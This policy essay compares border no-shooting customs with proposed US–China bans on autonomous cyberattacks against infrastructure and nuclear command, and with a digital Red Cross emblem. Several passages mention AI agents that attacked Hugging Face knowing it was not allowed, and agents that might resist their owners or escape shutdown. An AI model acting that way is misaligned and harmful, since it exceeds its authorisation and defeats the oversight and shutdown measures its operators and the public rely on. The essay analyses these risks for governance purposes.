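Soldiers may still carry guns, but by a custom that grew up around the agreements, they did not use them when patrols confronted each other. Breaches are easy to notice because everyone nearby hears a shot. Either government has a right to ask the other to explain a doubtful situation, and local commanders meet at fixed points along the border.

The two-kilometre limit is ambiguous where the two sides draw the line in different places. On the northern shore of Pangong Lake their claims are about eight kilometres apart, so a soldier could be well outside the limit on one map and inside it on the other. Some provisions of the 1996 agreement explicitly depend on a common understanding of the line, but the two governments have exchanged maps only for the short middle section. The soldiers seem to have followed a simpler rule, that nobody shoots at the other side anywhere. This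 rule resembles Schelling's example of "no gas" and works without a map. After an ambush killed four Indian soldiers in 1975, no soldier died in a clash on the border for 45 years.

### The clash in the Galwan valley

That ended on the night of 15 June 2020, when Indian and Chinese troops who were supposed to be pulling back from a standoff fought for hours in the Galwan valley with stones, iron bars and clubs studded with nails. Some fell into the freezing river. Twenty Indian soldiers died, including a colonel, and China acknowledged eight months later that it had lost four. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the Indian soldiers had carried firearms but not used them, in keeping with long-standing practice under the agreements.

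Everyone knew whose soldiers had fought, but each government accused the other of crossing the line and starting the fight. Better attribution could not have settled this, because there was no agreed line to compare with even a perfect record of every soldier's position.

The ban probably prevented much worse violence. Hundreds of men were fighting in the dark, at least some of them carrying rifles, and a few shots could have started a battle that brought in the artillery behind them. Both countries also have nuclear weapons and had other reasons to avoid a war, so the agreements were not the only restraint. But a soldier who has just seen his colonel killed is unlikely to be thinking about nuclear strategy, and the habit of not shooting seems to have held even then.

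The ban did not stop the two armies from killing each other by other means. It may have made fights more likely, because soldiers who don't expect to be shot risk less by pushing, throwing stones and bringing clubs next time. Troops had already brawled at Pangong Lake in 2017 and again in May 2020. The same worry applies to drones as a lower step on the escalation ladder.

After Galwan, India allowed its commanders to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. On 7 September 2020 someone fired the first acknowledged shots in 45 years, and each army accused the other of firing them into the air as a warning. Nobody was hit, and when soldiers fought again in the eastern Himalayas in December 2022, they went back to using clubs. The ban on firearms survived this breach, although Schelling had feared that a single breach would ruin the ban on nuclear weapons. Perhaps it survived because a shot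 in the air still left an obvious place to stop before shooting at people.

The agreements were about guns and aircraft and were not written with software in mind. Gunfire from a robot within two kilometres of the line would violate the ban just as a soldier's would, whether a person or software had chosen the target. It is less clear whether a surveillance drone counts as a reconnaissance aircraft.

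An Indian drone crossed the line near Sikkim in late 2017 and crashed on the Chinese side, months after a long standoff nearby at Doklam. India said it had lost contact with the drone because of a technical problem, and that its border guards had immediately alerted the Chinese and asked for help finding it. China protested that India had violated its territory, but the matter went no further. India's alert was close to the notice of lost control that Shugart proposes, and it seems to have worked because the border guards on the two sides were still talking. North Korea, by contrast, stopped answering the South's calls on the military hotlines in April 2023, seven months before either government gave up the no-fly zone.

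## Putting critical infrastructure and nuclear decisions off-limits to automation

The bans in Korea and the Himalayas were defined by distance from a border, but computer networks have no such border. One data centre may hold the records of a hospital, a bank and an arms manufacturer from three different countries. Attacks also spread. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers whom Western governments identified as Russian disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. This cut a manufacturer's remote connection to 5,800 of its wind turbines in central Europe.

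Governments can instead agree not to attack certain kinds of targets, wherever the computers are, or not to leave certain decisions to a machine. They have tried both, with mixed results.

### A US and Chinese ban on autonomous attacks

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the most direct proposal in *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs. According to Lara Translate's summary of the article, they want the United States and China to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, adopt rules for reporting major incidents and share tools for managing crises. They fear that AI agents could hide in networks across many parts of an economy for long periods and then delete enough data to bring much of the economy to a halt. Until now, attackers have needed months of skilled work to get into such networks and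 have risked losing their access whenever they used it.

In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which is based on a longer report, researchers at the institute focus on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". They define these as systems that can run an operation that would now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some of these abilities, but their attack lasted only five days.

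The researchers doubt that states would give up such agents, because the agents are too useful for spying and states have not even managed to ban autonomous weapons. They propose two narrower commitments. States would promise not to use the agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems, and would affirm that existing norms against attacking infrastructure and civilians also apply to agents. The second commitment would prohibit nothing new, but it would stop a government from arguing that the norms cover only human hackers.

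The researchers also want shared procedures for reporting agents that behave abnormally, and they want governments to negotiate agreements in advance on shutting down runaway agents. They think direct talks between Washington and Beijing may achieve more than the UN.

Even an honest government could find it awkward to report a stray agent. If a Chinese agent strayed from its target into an American water company, Beijing could help by explaining how to switch it off. But the researchers suggest that only the owner should know the shutdown trigger, because an enemy could otherwise use it. Revealing the trigger might let the United States disable every other copy of the agent. China could avoid this by using a different trigger for each operation, but it would have to plan for that before launch.

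An agent designed to evade an enemy's defences may also be good at resisting its owner. The researchers think that early agents are unlikely to escape control permanently, but that the consequences could be catastrophic if one did. They also point out that contact between an agent and its operators makes the operators easier to trace, which gives a state a reason to let its agents run alone. Better attribution could therefore encourage states to use agents that they are more likely to lose control of.

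According to Lara Translate's summary, Rosen and Kraprayoon accept that criminals and other non-state groups will never obey such an agreement and that attribution will get harder. They trust cooperation and a rapid response more than written rules. A ban between governments could still help if each side also promised to act against hackers on its own territory. The United States wanted that promise from Russia in 2021.

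### The UN's infrastructure norm

The UN's 11 voluntary norms of 2015 cover critical infrastructure as well as attribution. Under them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches the state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

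Because the norm refers to existing obligations, it adds little to the law. The word "intentionally" also gives a government an obvious excuse if its agent escapes, since the government can say it did not intend what the agent did. A norm for autonomous systems would need to cover reckless use as well.

The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, but the United States did not formally accuse Russian officers until 2020, in an indictment that also covered NotPetya. In December 2016, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

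On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked a heating plant and about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing power. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm, the GRU group behind NotPetya, while Poland's own response team found links to a group that the FBI associates with a different Russian agency, the FSB. Either finding would point to the Russian state, so the disagreement mattered less for deciding legal responsibility than for identifying the hackers.

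No government openly claims a right to black out another country in peacetime, and successful attacks on power grids have been rare outside Ukraine. The norm against such attacks may partly explain this, but they are also difficult and could provoke retaliation. The norm's effect is clearest when a victim accuses another state of an attack and can cite a rule that state has endorsed.

### Biden's list of 16 sectors

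In May 2021, criminals shut down Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. American officials believed the criminals were in Russia. When President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva the following month, he said that critical infrastructure should be off-limits to attack "by cyber or any other means" and gave him a list of 16 sectors. Putin did not publicly accept the list, but the two presidents agreed that their experts would hold talks.

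The list came from existing American policy and covered a large part of the economy, including energy, water, hospitals, finance, food, information technology, the defence industry and "commercial facilities" such as hotels and shopping centres. Very few serious attacks on American companies would fall outside it, so Biden had to either respond to an enormous number of breaches or let some pass, which would show Moscow that he did not mean the whole list. A rule against attacks on power or water would have been much closer to the simple limits that Schelling thought would last.

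On 2 July, sixteen days after the meeting, a criminal group called REvil used software from the company Kaseya to attack up to 1,500 businesses. A week later, Biden called Putin and urged him to act against such groups. In September another group, BlackMatter, attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. The cooperative protested that it was critical infrastructure, but the hackers replied that their rules protected only vital human needs and did not cover it.

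Biden's efforts led to some cooperation from Russia. In January 2022, Russia's FSB arrested 14 alleged members of REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. The cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

In January 2024, hackers calling themselves the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. The damage was slight, but water was one of the listed sectors. American prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that the GRU had founded, funded and directed the group. If they are right, the Russian state attacked that sector through people it could disown.

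The list's effect is hard to judge. Russia may have arrested the REvil suspects because of the list, because of Biden's threats, or because it wanted something in return while its army was gathering on Ukraine's border.

### Why spying can look like preparation for an attack

Spies and saboteurs often begin the same way. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* describes how hackers inside the networks of American telecommunications companies used passwords stolen in unrelated attacks, installed malware and hijacked legitimate programs to keep control. They then moved between companies to find the best places to spy from. A saboteur could use the same passwords and hidden access, and might need only one more command to cause damage. If the intruder is an autonomous agent, outsiders may not know whether its instructions include that command.

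The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. They concluded it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, partly because its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. China denies involvement. Even if the agencies are right, the group had only prepared for an attack and had not cut off anyone's power or water.

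An agreement that depends on the purpose of an intrusion is very hard to enforce. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, though both could still spy for national security. To prove a breach, a government therefore had to know what the hackers meant to do with the stolen files. Chinese hacking of American companies declined, but the decline had started before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

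A ban limited to autonomous attacks would still allow people to cause the same kind of harm manually. In the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, hackers took over the grid operators' computers and opened circuit breakers by hand, while at least one engineer watched the cursor move across the screen. In 2016, malware caused another blackout by sending the commands itself at a preset time. The ban would have permitted the first attack. Lawyers could dispute whether it covered the second, because people had given the malware its targets in advance.

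The table applies three possible bans to these events and to an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

| Event | Breaks a ban on autonomous attacks? | Breaks a ban on all attacks? | Breaks a ban on entering control systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015: hackers open breakers by hand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2016: malware opens breakers at a set time | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Volt Typhoon: hackers wait inside networks | No | No | Only if they reached the controls |
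| Hypothetical: an escaped test agent causes a blackout | Yes, unless intent is required | Yes, unless intent is required | Yes |

Under a ban on only autonomous attacks, a victim would have to prove that the grid was attacked, who attacked it, and that no person approved the decisive step. The last proof, which a ban on all attacks would not require, usually depends on the attacker's own records, and the attacker could claim that an officer had approved that step. A narrow ban could also suggest that attacks by human hackers are acceptable.

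Governments may refuse to sign the wider ban, since many want to keep the option of attacking a rival's infrastructure. And in wartime a power station can be a lawful target, so a commander forbidden to shut it down by hacking might bomb it instead, which would do more lasting damage. The ban should therefore apply only in peacetime. Whether that would cover the two Ukrainian blackouts is debatable, because Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east when they happened.

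A ban on entering control systems, the computers that open breakers and run pumps, would apply at an earlier stage of an attack. These systems contain little worth stealing except information about how to disrupt them, so an intruder's presence could count as a breach by itself, as an armed drone's would in an exclusion zone. But the victim would have to find the intruder first, and Volt Typhoon avoided detection for years. The United States and China would also have to give up preparations that their militaries may consider essential for a war over Taiwan.

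Trust would be a problem for any of these bans. Responsible Statecraft reports that American and Chinese interviewees were both unsure whether they could fully trust the other side to keep an agreement against this kind of hacking. It recommends channels for discussing routine incidents as well as crises. Routine use would at least give officials some practice judging each other's explanations before a serious accident.

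### Human control over nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such agreement between the two countries, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A month earlier, the Biden administration had prohibited using AI to get around nuclear launch procedures, but China had resisted making a public declaration.

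The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves each country free to use AI to detect an attack, recommend a response, choose targets or guide a missile. Mistakes at those stages could be just as dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If software produced a similar false warning today and recommended immediate retaliation, a president with a few minutes to decide could order a nuclear strike and still comply with the statement.

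The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a leader's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" could reasonably include the warning system that Petrov distrusted, though the promise does not define which actions are critical.

The Lima statement has no means of verification, and it is hard to imagine a useful one. Inspectors would need access to highly secret computers, and the software could change after they left. Both governments still have a strong reason to keep the promise, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The temptation to automate is greatest for a state that fears an enemy could kill its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. It was designed to transmit launch orders after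 an attack, reportedly with a small crew still in the loop.

The statement was political, so it did not legally bind either country. It had no expiry date, and neither government appears to have publicly withdrawn it, though Biden left office two months later. The American position has some support in domestic law, because Congress made it national policy in December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

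### What the talks of 2026 added

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That possibility also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it reveals.

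American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks with China before the two presidents met again in September. According to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, the American proposal was for AI companies on both sides to police themselves and share information that could stop attacks from spreading. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, went further, privately suggesting a joint system for monitoring agents in real time.

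The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Washington and Beijing did announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

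The channel could be useful after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but the announcements did not define an incident or require either side to report one.

Trump and Xi may have made a broader commitment on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

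These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision and would probably forbid a drone from picking its own target. The second covers only major actions. The third requires only that a person start the operation, however much the machine decides afterwards. A person launched the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, so the third rule would have permitted that attack even if it counted as a major operation.

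None of the three clearly covers hacking by civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. A person can also be "involved" without being in control, for example by approving a plan without time to check it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until the two countries publish an agreed text, it is safer to treat the commitment as Bessent's account of a conversation than as a new limit that either could hold the other to.

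### A digital emblem

A ban on attacking certain targets works better if attackers can recognise them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a digital version of the red cross to mark computer systems that the law of war protects. A software agent that cannot see the sign on a hospital's roof could read this digital mark in a fraction of a second.

Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich designed one version of a digitally signed mark that a hospital's server could present. Governments or other authorities would vouch for the signature, so a forger could not easily copy the mark onto a military system. Attackers could also check for the mark without revealing that they were doing so, which matters because a hacker who had to identify himself first would probably not check.

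The digital emblem would mark protection that already exists, since hospitals are protected in war whether or not they carry a sign. It would cover medical services and Red Cross operations, but not power grids. Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations have their own international sign, three orange circles in a row, which could also have a digital version.

The digital emblem is still a proposal without specific legal force. The Red Cross published its plan in 2022, and an international conference of states and Red Cross societies encouraged further work in October 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. States would have to recognise the emblem in law, perhaps by amending an annex to the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol.

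The main objection is that attackers could use the mark to find targets. Criminals who extort money from hospitals could search for it automatically. This adds little risk for a hospital whose website already gives its name, but much more for a medical server in a shared data centre that would otherwise look like every other machine. The owner could leave such a server unmarked, but an attacker willing to respect the mark would then have no warning that the server is medical.

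The emblem would be most useful with an agent that follows its instructions but does not know whose network it has entered. It would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, which understood that their attack was not allowed. But if an agent on a hosted model read the emblem and attacked anyway, the provider's records could be evidence that it had seen the warning, which would make it harder for the agent's owner to claim the attack was an honest mistake.

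Public marks are a poor way to protect nuclear command systems, because no state would advertise where they are. The institute's researchers worry that an attack on ordinary infrastructure could accidentally affect nuclear command systems connected to it. An agent ordered to avoid these systems might not detect that it had reached one.

Rivals can exchange lists privately instead. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, including after their brief conflict in May 2025. Those lists cover reactors, fuel plants and similar sites, but neither country tells the other where its nuclear command posts are.
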